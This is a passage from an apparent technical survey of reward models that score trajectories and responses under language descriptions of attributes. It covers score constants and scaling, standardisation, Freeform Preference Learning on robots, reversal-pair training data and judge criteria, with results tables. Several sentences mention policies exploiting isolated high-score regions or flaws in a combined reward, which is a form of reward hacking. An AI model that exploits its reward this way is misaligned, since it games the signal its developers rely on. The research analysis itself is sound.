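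Another argument for keeping ties is that they can make the scores harder for a policy to exploit during training. *SoliReward* (2025), another study of video generation, warns that training only on clear wins and losses keeps pushing scores apart, particularly when the labels cover specific attributes. This can create isolated regions of very high score that a policy learns to exploit. *SoliReward* therefore treats acceptable videos as tied with one another, but not rejected videos, because one may be much more deformed than another.

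Ties create an additional problem when a model scores many attributes. Tie rates differ between attributes, so any way of handling ties that stretches or shrinks score differences does so by a different amount for each attribute.

### The free constant for each attribute

Adding 10 to every score for "carefulness" while leaving the "speed" scores alone doesn't change the loss. Neither does adding any other number $c(l)$ that depends on the description but not on the trajectory, because it cancels just as $b(l)$ did in the additive model. The labels therefore can't determine $c(l)$, and its value depends on arbitrary factors such as the network's starting weights. If a run scores 1.2 for speed and −0.7 for carefulness, we can't conclude that it was more fast than careful, because a model with the same loss could give it 1.2 and 9.3.

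In language models, the constant can also depend on the prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, write this as a free function $C(x)$ of the prompt $x$. A clarity score of 3 for an answer about tax law may therefore not be comparable with a 3 for an answer about cooking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, and shouldn't read its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

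For some calculations, the constant doesn't matter. For example, if a developer ranks runs by the sum of their speed and carefulness scores, shifting all the scores for one attribute changes every total by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The constant does matter for a rule such as "carefulness must be at least 1", or for ranking runs by their weakest attribute.

The scale of the scores causes problems even when they are simply added together. Labels constrain the scale, because doubling every score changes the predicted probabilities, but the resulting scale reflects how consistently people judge rather than any physical quantity. If 99 of 100 judges order two runs the same way, the best-fitting difference in score is ln(99/1), or about 4.6. If 86 of 100 do, it is ln(86/14), or about 1.8. An attribute that people judge inconsistently therefore gets smaller score differences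 and counts for less in an unweighted sum, however much the user cares about it.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured a similar effect by swapping labels in a data set of overall preferences between chatbot responses. With 10% of the labels swapped, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses shrank steadily as more labels were swapped. The average gap halved at about 16% of labels swapped for one model and about 33% for another. Scores for two attributes could therefore be almost equally accurate but on very different scales.

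At the other extreme, if all the labels for an attribute fit a single ordering, the loss keeps falling as the scores spread out, so no finite scale is best. The scale then depends on when training stops. Torne and colleagues, for example, kept the version of their reward model with the highest validation accuracy in the first 500 passes through the data. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so selecting on it does not control the scale.

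### Standardising the scores

A common remedy is to standardise the scores for each attribute over a fixed set of trajectories. The developer scores every trajectory in the set under description $l$, calculates the mean $\mu_l$ and the standard deviation $s_l$, and uses

$$z(\tau, l) = \frac{r(\tau, l) - \mu_l}{s_l}$$

Subtracting the mean removes $c(l)$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Suppose the speed scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the carefulness scores have a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A run with raw scores of 7 and −9.5 gets 1.5 for speed and 1.0 for carefulness, so it stands out from the rest of the set slightly more for its speed than for its carefulness.

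Dong and colleagues instead rescale each attribute so that the lowest score in the data set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This gives users an intuitive range, but two extreme trajectories determine the scale for all the others.

In both methods, the new scores describe a trajectory's position within a particular data set. A run that scores 1.5 for speed among slow robots may score −1 among fast ones. If a policy improves and developers add its new runs to the set, the scores of old runs can fall. A user who asks for "carefulness: 2" is asking for behaviour that is unusually careful for that data set, but it may still be careless enough to break glasses.

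Standardisation also doesn't establish that one unit of speed is worth one unit of carefulness, so the user still has to decide how much each attribute matters. If every robot in the data set is about equally careful, dividing their carefulness scores by the small standard deviation magnifies small differences, many of which may be reward model errors.

Standardising the scores cannot correct a wrong ordering. If the carefulness score measures slowness, the standardised score will too. Two descriptions of the same attribute, such as "speed" and "fast", can each produce scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 but rank the trajectories differently. Subtracting one mean for all prompts also won't remove the free constant if it varies with the prompt.

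Wang and colleagues propose a different correction for language models, which first subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Both scores include the same constant, so subtracting removes it even if it depends on the prompt. For harmlessness, they subtracted the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they subtracted an estimate of the score that only the best 15% of the untrained model's responses would reach.

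Wang and colleagues also found a problem with adding the scores after this subtraction. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two attributes, and another has a 99% chance on one attribute but only 45% on the other. Bradley–Terry scores are log-odds, so the totals are 2.20 + 2.20 for the first and 4.60 − 0.20 for the second. Both come to about 4.4, so training a policy on the sum does not favour the first response, although it is good on both attributes. They therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which favours the first. Their justification assumes that judgements of the two attributes are independent once the prompt and response are fixed.

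### Freeform Preference Learning

*AlignDiff* and *Relative Behavioral Attributes* start from a list of attributes that the researchers chose. In Freeform Preference Learning, Torne and colleagues let annotators name the attributes. An annotator watches videos of two complete robot runs side by side, types the attributes that seem relevant, and for each one picks the better run or marks the two runs as equivalent. The training procedure drops the "equivalent" labels.

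The annotator's own words then become part of the reward model's input. The model is Qwen 3.5 VL 4B, a pretrained vision-language model. Its prompt begins with "What is the score for" and the attribute, followed by images from 20 moments sampled from the run, taken by a camera on the robot's wrist and another with a view of the scene. Training adjusts all of the model except the part that encodes images.

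The trajectory's score is the sum of one number, $g$, for each sampled moment:

$$r(\tau, l) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} g(o_{1:i}, l)$$

Here $o_{1:i}$ is everything the cameras recorded up to moment $i$, so each term can reflect a movement that took several moments, such as a jerk.

Torne and colleagues plotted these rewards for one run in which a robot set a table. The rewards rose at relevant events, such as when the robot placed the cup. A model trained on overall preferences had a large spike near the end, when nothing important happened. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the loss does not require such timing. The labels constrain only the total, and because each term can depend on the whole history, the model could reach the same total by putting all the reward at the last moment.

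#### What the annotators wrote

Annotators named their own attributes for one of the four real-robot tasks, moving a piece of toast from a tray to a plate. They compared 295 pairs of runs and gave about 1,477 judgements under 41 labels. These labels fall into six topics, and the three most common (plating quality, hygiene and speed) each have between 283 and 288 mentions, or nearly one per pair. Annotators therefore seem to have judged nearly the same attributes every time under different names.

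The researchers set the attributes in advance for the other three tasks: folding shorts, setting a table and putting a cube in a bowl. Their account of the shorts task isn't entirely consistent, because they also say its annotators wrote their own criteria. They report that these annotators first looked at whether each fold happened at all, then at wrinkles and alignment once the robot had improved.

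Annotators gave freeform labels about 1.85 times faster per label than overall preferences, because they gave several labels each time they viewed a pair. At five labels per pair, about the average for the toast task, an annotator would still spend about 2.7 times as long on each pair as they would giving an overall preference.

Annotators were asked which run they preferred on each attribute, not which run showed more of it. For "speed", the two answers are usually the same. But for an attribute like "damage to environment", an annotator who prefers the run with less damage trains the model to give low damage a high score, the opposite of what the description literally means. This does no harm if everyone uses the same convention, but it could cause errors when the description is reworded, because a pretrained model has learned what "damage" normally means.

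#### From scores to a policy

A developer could now combine the scores into one reward and apply ordinary reinforcement learning. Torne and colleagues argue that this makes it easier for a policy to exploit flaws in the reward, and that keeping the scores separate allows more control. They train the policy by imitation, with the scores as an extra input:

1. Choose a small set of descriptions, removing synonyms.
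2. Score every recorded run under each description and standardise the results.
3. Train the policy to reproduce the actions in each run, given the task and that run's scores written out as text.
4. When using the robot, write in the scores that the run should have.

The policy starts from π0.5, a pretrained robot model that takes camera images and instructions as input. In the toast task, its prompt lists a score for each of speed, smoothness, destroying the toast, hygiene and plating quality. The policy learns from both good and bad runs, each with its scores, so a user can ask for different behaviour by changing the scores in the prompt. Developers can also repeat the whole process with new runs and new labels.

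The table shows average success on the real robot, with 20 runs per method. "Imitation" copies the demonstrations, and "filtered imitation" adds the robot's own successful runs. The two methods with overall preferences use the same policy training as Freeform Preference Learning, but condition on a single score for overall quality.

| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
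| Imitation | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Filtered imitation | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Overall preference, same number of pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Overall preference, more labels | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The "more labels" row is the most informative comparison. Annotators gave 1,492 overall preferences for the toast task, slightly more than the number of freeform labels, and the policy still succeeded in only 10% of runs against 70%. So the advantage doesn't come simply from having more labels. One toast run might use the spatula but drop the toast while another moves it with bare gripper fingers, and a single preference between them doesn't tell the robot what it should copy from each. (For the shorts, collecting a full match would have cost too much, so the researchers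 matched annotation time generously instead.)

The cube task favours the new method by design. The robot must put the cube in whichever of three bowls the user wants. The freeform policy has a separate score for each bowl, while one overall score is a poor way to specify that choice. Without this task, Freeform Preference Learning still averages much higher than filtered imitation (0.73 against 0.40).

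#### How much of the gain comes from language

These results support labelling attributes separately, but they provide little evidence about whether the reward model needs to read descriptions. In the simulated experiments, Torne and colleagues replaced the language input with a fixed output for each attribute. The method still worked well, with a success rate of 0.84 on a task that required placing two objects in the right order without dropping them. A system with fixed outputs can also accept free wording from users. Dong and colleagues compare a user's instruction with a stored list of sentences, find the most similar one, and adjust the attribute it refers to. For example, "Please move faster" is matched to the speed setting without any change to the reward model.

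In the simulations, success also depended heavily on how the policy used the scores. Torne and colleagues tried weighted regression, which combines the scores into one number and imitates high-scoring runs more strongly. With the same multi-attribute reward model, it succeeded on the two-object task at a rate of 0.18, compared with 0.84 for the policy conditioned on the attribute scores. A policy conditioned on a single overall score reached 0.79 with an equal number of labels. With only three repetitions and standard errors of 0.06 and 0.09, 0.79 and 0.84 are not clearly different. Most of the improvement on this task therefore came from conditioning the policy on a score, and little from having several attributes. Weighted regression is only one way to use a combined reward, though, so its poor result doesn't show that other ways would fail.

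Separate attributes helped more in a task where a robot arm placed a nut on one of two pegs. The recorded data contained fast and slow runs for the left peg but only slow runs for the right. When asked for both "right peg" and high speed, the policy placed the nut on the right peg faster than any other method in the comparison. Its throughput, a measure that combines success with speed, was 1.19, against 0.83 for weighted regression and 0.73 for the better of the two overall-preference policies. The policy had applied what it learned about speed on the left peg to the right peg. Both attributes had labels, so this result tests a new combination of attributes, not a held-out attribute.

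Torne and colleagues also switched the goal to the left peg without retraining. They describe their method as the only one that did well on both goals, which is true of throughput. But the policies conditioned on an overall score also placed the nut on the left peg in 96% to 97% of attempts, though more slowly. They presumably succeeded because asking for a low score produced the behaviour that annotators had liked less.

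The argument for conditioning a reward model on language is that it can apply what it learns from one description to others. Torne and colleagues point out that annotators may write "speed", "fast" or "efficient" for the same idea, and that a model with pretrained knowledge of language can learn from all three. This is plausible, but they report no accuracy for the reward model on rewordings or held-out attributes, and no comparison with a model that merges synonyms before training. The policy also uses a fixed set of descriptions, so the robot results don't depend on how the reward model handles unfamiliar ones. Researchers could use the toast data to test rewordings by removing "fast" from training and checking whether the model orders runs correctly when given that word. They could then test held-out attributes by removing every label about speed and checking again.

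### Learning from comparative remarks

Yang and colleagues learn what a particular user wants from remarks such as "move farther from the stove", which the user can make after watching only one run. Once they have trained their separate encoders for trajectories and phrases, they treat each remark as a preference. If the user watches a run with vector $\phi$ and makes a remark with vector $\psi_l$, they take $\phi + \psi_l$ as the vector of a hypothetical improved run and train a separate reward function to score it higher than the original.

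The user could have commented on something else, such as speed, but chose the distance to the stove. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the chosen change matters more to the user, so they also train the reward function to prefer $\phi + \psi_l$ to the imagined results of other remarks. Unlike such a remark, a comparison labelled "carefulness" shows only which run was more careful, not how much the user cares about carefulness.

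The robot may not be able to perform the imagined run, since adding two vectors doesn't guarantee a feasible movement. Even so, the method did well in a small study in which ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Their ratings were 23.9% higher on average than for learning from overall comparisons, and each response took 11.3% less time, including typing. Nine of the ten considered the remarks time-efficient, against one for comparisons, but eight found comparisons convenient, against six for the remarks.

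Pretrained knowledge of language was not enough by itself. When Yang and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only the trajectory encoder, accuracy on the two simulated arms fell by about nine percentage points, to 76.3% and 73.4%. They also acknowledge that the system can handle only remarks about objects in its training data.

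## Making the score depend on the description

When attributes tend to agree, a reward model can do well on attribute-labelled comparisons without using the attribute. Accurate answers are often clear too, so a model that has learned only which answer is better overall will match most of the accuracy labels and most of the clarity labels.

### How far the shortcut goes

Suppose every pair of answers has one label for accuracy and one for clarity, and the two labels agree on 85% of pairs. A model that ignores the description picks the same answer both times. On the pairs where the labels agree, it can get both right. On the other 15% it always gets one right and one wrong. Its accuracy over all the labels can therefore reach

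$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.925$$

On the preference-reversal pairs alone, the same model scores exactly 50%, however much it has learned about good answers.

The training loss does little to discourage this shortcut. A model that scores both answers equally has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on each label. Learning one overall ordering can bring the loss close to zero on the pairs that agree but no lower than 0.69 on the pairs that reverse, for an average of about 0.10. The shortcut therefore removes 85% of the loss, and only removing the other 15% requires reading the description. If annotators make a few mistakes, a developer could easily mistake an accuracy plateau at 92% for the limit set by noisy labels.

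A model can also have a high average score but low accuracy on the reversal pairs. If reversals make up 15% of the pairs, and a model scores 95% overall and gets every agreeing pair right, its accuracy on the reversals is (0.95 − 0.85)/0.15, or only 67%.

In some published test sets, an evaluator can usually choose correctly without seeing the criterion. Preference Bench contains 1,998 comparisons, each with a written criterion. When Pitis and colleagues tested Prometheus-2, an evaluator trained on similar data, it chose correctly 95.0% of the time without the criterion and 95.1% with it.

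### Data in which every preference reverses

To remove the shortcut, Pitis and colleagues built a data set in which each pair of responses comes with two contexts that favour different responses. One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response, which covers vitamins and the history of Hawaiian pizza, is better if the criterion is nutritional and historical fact. The second, which covers sales and supply chains, is better if the criterion is the effect on the food industry.

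They produced the examples in four steps:

1. They took about 42,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a large collection of chatbot prompts and responses, and left out prompts with an explicitly correct answer.
2. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two responses, with each response clearly better under one of the criteria. The criteria had to come from different categories on a list of 40, such as "Factual Accuracy" or "Sustainability". The instructions asked for unrelated criteria instead of direct opposites, and for two responses that were both good.
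3. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each proposal against five requirements, with a warning that most proposals would fail. About 32,000 pairs survived.
4. For each criterion, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a scenario of up to 100 words that implied the criterion without stating it. After another check, the researchers dropped the whole pair if either half had failed.

This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. Each pair has two contexts, so there are 22,334 examples with criteria and the same number with scenarios.

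To check the labels, the researchers judged 100 random examples of each kind themselves, with the labels hidden and the responses in random order. They agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios. With samples this small, the true rates could be as low as about 94% and 91%. The check would have been stronger with outside judges, because the researchers knew what kind of contrast the instructions had asked for.

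### The context-aware reward model

Pitis and colleagues started from Mistral RM, a seven-billion-parameter reward model already trained on ordinary preferences. It reads the context and one response and returns a score. They trained it for one pass over about 34,000 comparisons, which took eight hours on one graphics processor. They used one randomly chosen criterion and one randomly chosen scenario from each reversal pair. The other 13,333 comparisons were ordinary ones from UltraFeedback, with a generic context such as "Overall quality" or "N/A".

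The model doesn't need to see both directions of the same pair, because the direction is chosen at random. General quality no longer predicts the label in the reversal data, so the model can reliably reduce the loss there only by using the context.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices when each model received a context.

| Test set | Mistral RM, untuned | UltraRM, untuned | Llama 3 70B Instruct | GPT-4 Turbo | Context-aware model |
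|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal pairs, criteria | 86.7 | 87.6 | 92.5 | 90.1 | 98.5 |
| Reversal pairs, scenarios | 74.9 | 77.3 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 96.2 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 67.9 | 65.5 | 68.7 | 64.0 | 78.7 |
| Preference Bench | 91.5 | 91.0 | 92.9 | 86.0 | 91.9 |
| HHH | 90.5 | 89.1 | 91.4 | 87.3 | 91.9 |
| Reward Bench | 83.3 | 73.7 | 84.7 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| Chatbot Arena, guessed criterion | 79.3 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 78.1 |
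| Chatbot Arena, criterion written after seeing the user's choice | 85.9 | 85.8 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 90.9 |

Without a context, every model scored between 49% and 53% on the reversal pairs, so nearly all the accuracy above 50% comes from the context. The two untuned reward models reached about 87% on criteria, although neither had been trained to follow them. Training improved accuracy more on scenarios (21 percentage points) than on criteria (12 points), probably because the model has to work out what matters from a scenario. The same training raised a much smaller, two-billion-parameter model from 76.1% to 96.8% on criteria.

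The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4 Turbo, which had to rate each response separately with a whole number from 1 to 10 and no reasoning. The researchers broke ties at random. The Llama models could give finer scores because the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

Multifaceted Bench is a useful check because another group wrote it. Its contexts are system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot, and most models score close to 50% without them. The context-aware model scored 78.7% on this benchmark, about ten points higher than any other model in the comparison but still far below 98.5%.

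Pitis and colleagues also tested a criterion meant to reverse ordinary preferences. It asked for bad examples and said that poor responses should get higher ratings, so a model that followed it would rarely agree with the original labels. Llama 3 8B Instruct almost completely ignored the instruction, agreeing with 86.5% of the labels in Preference Bench, compared with 89.8% under the normal criteria. The context-aware model's agreement fell to 29.3% on Preference Bench but only to 51.8% on Chatbot Arena, where agreement was 39.3% for GPT-4 Turbo and 35.2% for Llama 3 70B Instruct. Its near-perfect accuracy on reversal pairs therefore didn't guarantee that it would follow a very different kind of description.

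### Were the test criteria new?

Pitis and colleagues' training and test sets share no prompts, but their criteria come from the same 40 categories. GPT-4 Turbo wrote each criterion for a particular prompt, so the exact wording in a test example is usually new. But the 20,334 training criteria average about 500 per category, and many of them are probably similar to a test criterion about, for example, economic impact. The 98.5% is therefore evidence about new responses and new wordings, but not about held-out attributes.

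The researchers also trained the same base model on 40,000 examples from the Preference Collection, the training set that accompanies Preference Bench. Accuracy on the reversal pairs rose by only four points for criteria and five for scenarios, and accuracy on Multifaceted Bench fell from 67.9% to 64.1%. The reversal mixture had fewer examples but raised all three scores much more. So the number of criteria-labelled comparisons seems to matter less than how often the criterion decides the answer.

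A third mixture, combining the Preference Collection with the Multifaceted and UltraFeedback training data, reached 93.1% on criteria and 86.1% on scenarios without any reversal data from Pitis and colleagues. This shows transfer from one collection of descriptions to another, but nobody removed the attributes the collections shared.

### Misreading a description and receiving the wrong one

A model that uses its description well can still give the wrong score if the description doesn't match what the user wants. The error bound from Pitis and colleagues, given earlier, separates the two problems. To derive it, write the true difference in value between two responses as $\Delta_c$ and the model's estimate under the criterion it received as $\hat\Delta_{\hat c}$. Then add and subtract $\hat\Delta_c$, the estimate the same model would have made under the right criterion:

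$$\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c} = (\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c) + (\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c})$$

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so the total error is at most the error under the right criterion plus the amount by which the wrong criterion changes the estimate.

Suppose a doctor asks about a drug, and a technical answer is worth 2 points more to her than a plain one. The model estimates this difference as 1.5 when the user is described as a doctor and −1 when the user is described as a patient. With the wrong description, the total error is therefore 3. Of this, 0.5 is the error the model makes even with the right description, and the other 2.5 comes from using the wrong one. The two parts add up exactly here, but in other cases they partly cancel, so their sum is only an upper limit on the total error.

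The second term is always zero for a model that ignores its description, because the model estimates the same difference under every criterion. All its error is therefore in the first term. Training on reversal pairs reduces the first term, but it also makes the model more sensitive to mistakes in the description.

Often there is no single known criterion, only a set of possible ones. If $p(z)$ is the probability that the user has criterion $z$ in mind and $\hat p(z)$ is the probability the model assigns to it, the bound becomes

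$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \sum_z p(z)\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| + \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z) - \hat p(z)|$$

The second sum multiplies each mistake about the user by the score difference under that criterion. A wrong guess about whether the user is a doctor does no harm if the model scores the two answers equally for doctors and patients.

The Chatbot Arena results roughly show how much the choice of criterion can matter. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria for each comparison, one from the prompt and responses alone and one after also seeing which response the user had picked. The context-aware model scored 78.1% with the first and 90.9% with the second. Some of this gap may come from criteria that reveal the user's choice. Pitis and colleagues point out that a context that names the preferred response would make scoring trivial and leave all the difficulty in choosing the context.

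They avoided most of this leakage in an experiment with user profiles. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test set as five imaginary users would, and then tried to reconstruct each user's profile from a few of that user's choices on training prompts. The context-aware model's average accuracy rose as the reconstruction improved:

| Profile given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Reconstructed from 2 choices | 63.7% |
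| Reconstructed from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Reconstructed from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The true profile | 80.3% |

The scoring model is the same in every row, so the four-point gap between the last two rows comes from imperfect profiles. Even with the true profile, the model's scores conflicted with about 20% of the labels. Some of these mismatches may come from inconsistent labelling by GPT-4 Turbo, which matched its own labels only 73.8% of the time when it scored the responses under the same profiles.

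A description can also be correct but incomplete. Yu and colleagues found that a principle naming several goals needs to rank them. Without a stated priority between, say, correctness and brevity, their model behaved more like an ordinary reward model.

### When a model writes its own criteria

Users often give no criterion, and some systems have a language model write one. In the DeepSeek study *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps. Two language models scored responses with no principles, with principles they had written themselves, and with filtered principles. For the filtered set, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the responses four times per example, and the researchers kept the principles that led to the correct ranking.

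| Model and principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, self-written | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B, none | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B, self-written | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B, filtered | 68.0% | 57.3% |

Self-written principles made almost no difference in three of the four cases. Filtered principles helped in all four, although by less than two points in three of them. The scoring model doesn't change between rows, so the improvement comes from the description, as in the second term of the bound.

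However, the filter used the correct answers, so it may have kept principles that happened to steer GPT-4o towards the right response, including some that only compensated for its scoring mistakes. In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues trained a model to write principles and score with them, rewarding it when its ranking was correct. Principles written by this model raised GPT-4o to 78.1% and 58.3% on the same test sets, slightly above the filtered principles. This partly answers the concern, because these principles were not selected using the test answers.

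If self-written criteria don't help, the scoring model may be ignoring them or the criteria may be poor. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, designed an experiment to distinguish these two explanations. They used the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more attractive style. For each of 300 examples, they had rubrics that GPT-5 rated good and others it rated bad.

| Rubric | Tulu 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
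|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The models clearly responded to the rubrics. Random rubrics barely changed the average because many had little effect and the helpful and harmful ones partly cancelled out. The ratings depended partly on how well a rubric separated the correct response from the wrong one, so the size of the effect is somewhat inflated here too.

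Kawabata and Sugawara then trained a model to label each rubric "helpful" or "misleading" and to judge without the misleading ones. This raised accuracy on the whole of RM-Bench from 81.3% to 87.8% for Qwen3 8B. The approach makes sense for predicting overall preference, but it might teach a model to overrule a user's legitimate request for a particular attribute, which reversal pairs are meant to prevent. The training data count a rubric as misleading if it pushes the model towards the response that the data set marks as worse, so a rubric about brevity would be misleading whenever the shorter response was worse overall.

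### Reversal tests on responses from real use

Pitis and colleagues used responses written to fit their criteria. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) started with existing responses instead. They took 10,794 comparisons of chatbot responses from the website LMArena, mostly about creative or everyday requests, and had GPT-4o suggest criteria under which each response would win. Two annotators reviewed 50 of these comparisons and found both responses acceptable in over 92% of them, so a reasonable person could often have chosen either.

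Each comparison appears once with criteria that favour the user's choice and once with criteria that favour the other response. The table shows accuracy in each direction on topics kept out of training.

| Model | Criteria favour the user's choice | Criteria favour the other response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, no criteria | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.2% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% |
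| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to compare two responses | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to score one response | 78.4% | 76.0% |

The first row necessarily averages exactly 50%. The untrained models did worse when the criteria went against the user's choice, which Jia and colleagues attribute to general preferences learned in earlier training. Even models that use the criteria therefore still rely partly on the shortcut. Training to compare responses removed the difference.

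The last row matters most for reward models. The successful version compares two responses and picks one, so it doesn't score a single trajectory. The version that scores trajectories individually, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, was about 20 points worse. Jia and colleagues suggest that a criterion such as "detailed" is hard to judge without a comparison. The scalar model from Pitis and colleagues reached 98.5%, but it started from an existing reward model and was tested on responses written to differ clearly. The two studies differ in too many ways to say how much each factor contributed.

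Jia and colleagues also reserved three broad groups of criteria for testing. Accuracy on these groups was 97.6% and 97.0% for the comparing version, almost the same as on new topics. But an automatic clustering method formed the groups, so training could still have included a synonym or the opposite of a reserved criterion.

In both studies, the criteria came from a language model. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for models that judge text and images, instead uses human labels for each criterion. Of its 425 prompts, 315 have at least two criteria that favour different responses, which gives 782 conflicting pairs of criteria. One of its measures counts a conflict as correct only if the judge gets both criteria right. A judge that ignores the criteria would get 50% of the individual criteria right but score 0% on this measure, which makes the shortcut much easier to spot. The measure is also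 demanding, since a judge that is right 80% of the time on each criterion, with independent errors, would score only 64%.

Results vary widely on how much LLM judges respond to a change in the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a test of medical advice, and reversed the meaning of the criterion while keeping the response fixed. The judge's verdict flipped for only 16.8% of responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) found a much larger effect for a judge that reasons in vectors instead of words. Changing one criterion moved that judge's preference by an average of 4.58 in log-odds, enough to turn an even choice into 99% confidence. By the end of the judge's reasoning, changing the criterion had a much larger effect than changing only the wording.

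The low flip rates may overstate the problem. A fairly small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites. For instance, an answer that mentions no dose satisfies neither "gives the right dose" nor "gives the wrong dose", so the verdict should be "no" both times. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) guards against this in a related test that uses a user's past choices as context. It reverses some of those choices and keeps only the cases where the data set's rules imply that the target preference should also reverse.

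A judge that writes its own criteria can hide the shortcut by choosing a response first and then marking it as the winner on every criterion, a form of attribute confusion. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) trains the judge to avoid this. It gives each criterion to a separate, fixed model that sees neither the other criteria nor the overall verdict, and rewards the judge for agreeing with that model.

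### The cost of reversal data

Pitis and colleagues kept a pair from only about a quarter of the original 42,000 prompts, and generating the data took far more computation than training the model. They asked for clear-cut examples, and acknowledge that this makes the preference rather easy to judge once the context is known. Their data are mostly in English and limited to single exchanges.

In the pineapple example, the criterion about the food industry contains the word "economic", and so does the response that should win under it. A model could get this pair right by matching words, without judging how well the response discusses economics. Pitis and colleagues report no word-matching baseline, so it isn't clear how many test pairs have this weakness. In a harder pair, both responses would discuss economics, one well and one badly, and their ranking would reverse under another criterion.

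When human labels cover several attributes, a developer can get more natural reversal pairs without further labelling by selecting the pairs whose labels disagree across attributes. *DyCoRM* (2026), which scores generated images by a chosen criterion, prioritises such pairs in its benchmark and recommends reporting their share of the test set.

Labelling mistakes matter more in a set selected this way. In the earlier example, two attributes truly agree on 850 of the 1,000 pairs. If each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 81 of those 850 pairs will look like reversals because of a single mistake, alongside about 136 real ones. More than a third of the apparent reversals would then be false, and a model that judged both attributes perfectly would score only about 81% across all the apparent reversals. Developers who build a reversal test from human labels therefore need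 several annotators for each pair that appears to reverse.

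## Text reward models on attributes absent from training

Reversal pairs train a reward model to use its description, but the criteria in those tests resembled criteria from training. An attribute that nobody has labelled is harder to score, because the training data has no comparisons of which trajectory has more of it. If the model still orders trajectories correctly, it must be using related attributes or what its language model learned from ordinary text.

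### What the labels leave undetermined

Suppose a fixed encoder turns a trajectory $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$, another turns a description $l$ into an embedding $e(l)$, and training adjusts only the matrix $W$ that connects them:

$$r(\tau, l) = \phi(\tau)^\top W e(l)$$

This example is much simpler than current text reward models. Let each embedding have three entries, with (1, 0, 0) for "speed" and (0, 1, 0) for "carefulness". Multiplying $W$ by (1, 0, 0) gives the first column of $W$, $w_1$, so the speed score is $\phi \cdot w_1$. Likewise, the carefulness score is $\phi \cdot w_2$. Neither score depends on $w_3$.

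For each labelled comparison, gradient descent changes $W$ by a multiple of $(\phi(\tau^+) - \phi(\tau^-))\, e(l)^\top$. The third column of this product is zero for both descriptions, so $w_3$ keeps its starting value however many labels the annotators provide.

Now suppose a user asks for "quietness", whose embedding is (0.2, 0.6, 0.77). The score is

$$r(\tau, \text{quietness}) = 0.2\, r(\tau, \text{speed}) + 0.6\, r(\tau, \text{carefulness}) + 0.77\, \phi(\tau) \cdot w_3$$

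The labels determine the speed and carefulness terms but not the last term, which accounts for about 60% of the embedding's squared length. For the robot that put glasses away twice, suppose the fast run scores 2 for speed and −1 for carefulness, and the slow run scores −1 and 2. The labelled terms then give the fast run −0.2 and the slow run 1.0, so the slow run appears quieter. But if the robot's motor whined throughout the slow run, the correct last term might lower that run's score by 1.54, to −0.54, making the fast run the quieter one.

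Such a model can still look competent. Suppose that, with the correct $w_3$, the values of $\phi \cdot w_1$, $\phi \cdot w_2$ and $\phi \cdot w_3$ vary independently across trajectories, each with the same normal distribution. A model whose $w_3$ stays at zero then produces quietness scores with a correlation of about 0.63 with the true ones. When two normally distributed scores have correlation $\rho$, they put a random pair in the same order with probability

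$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

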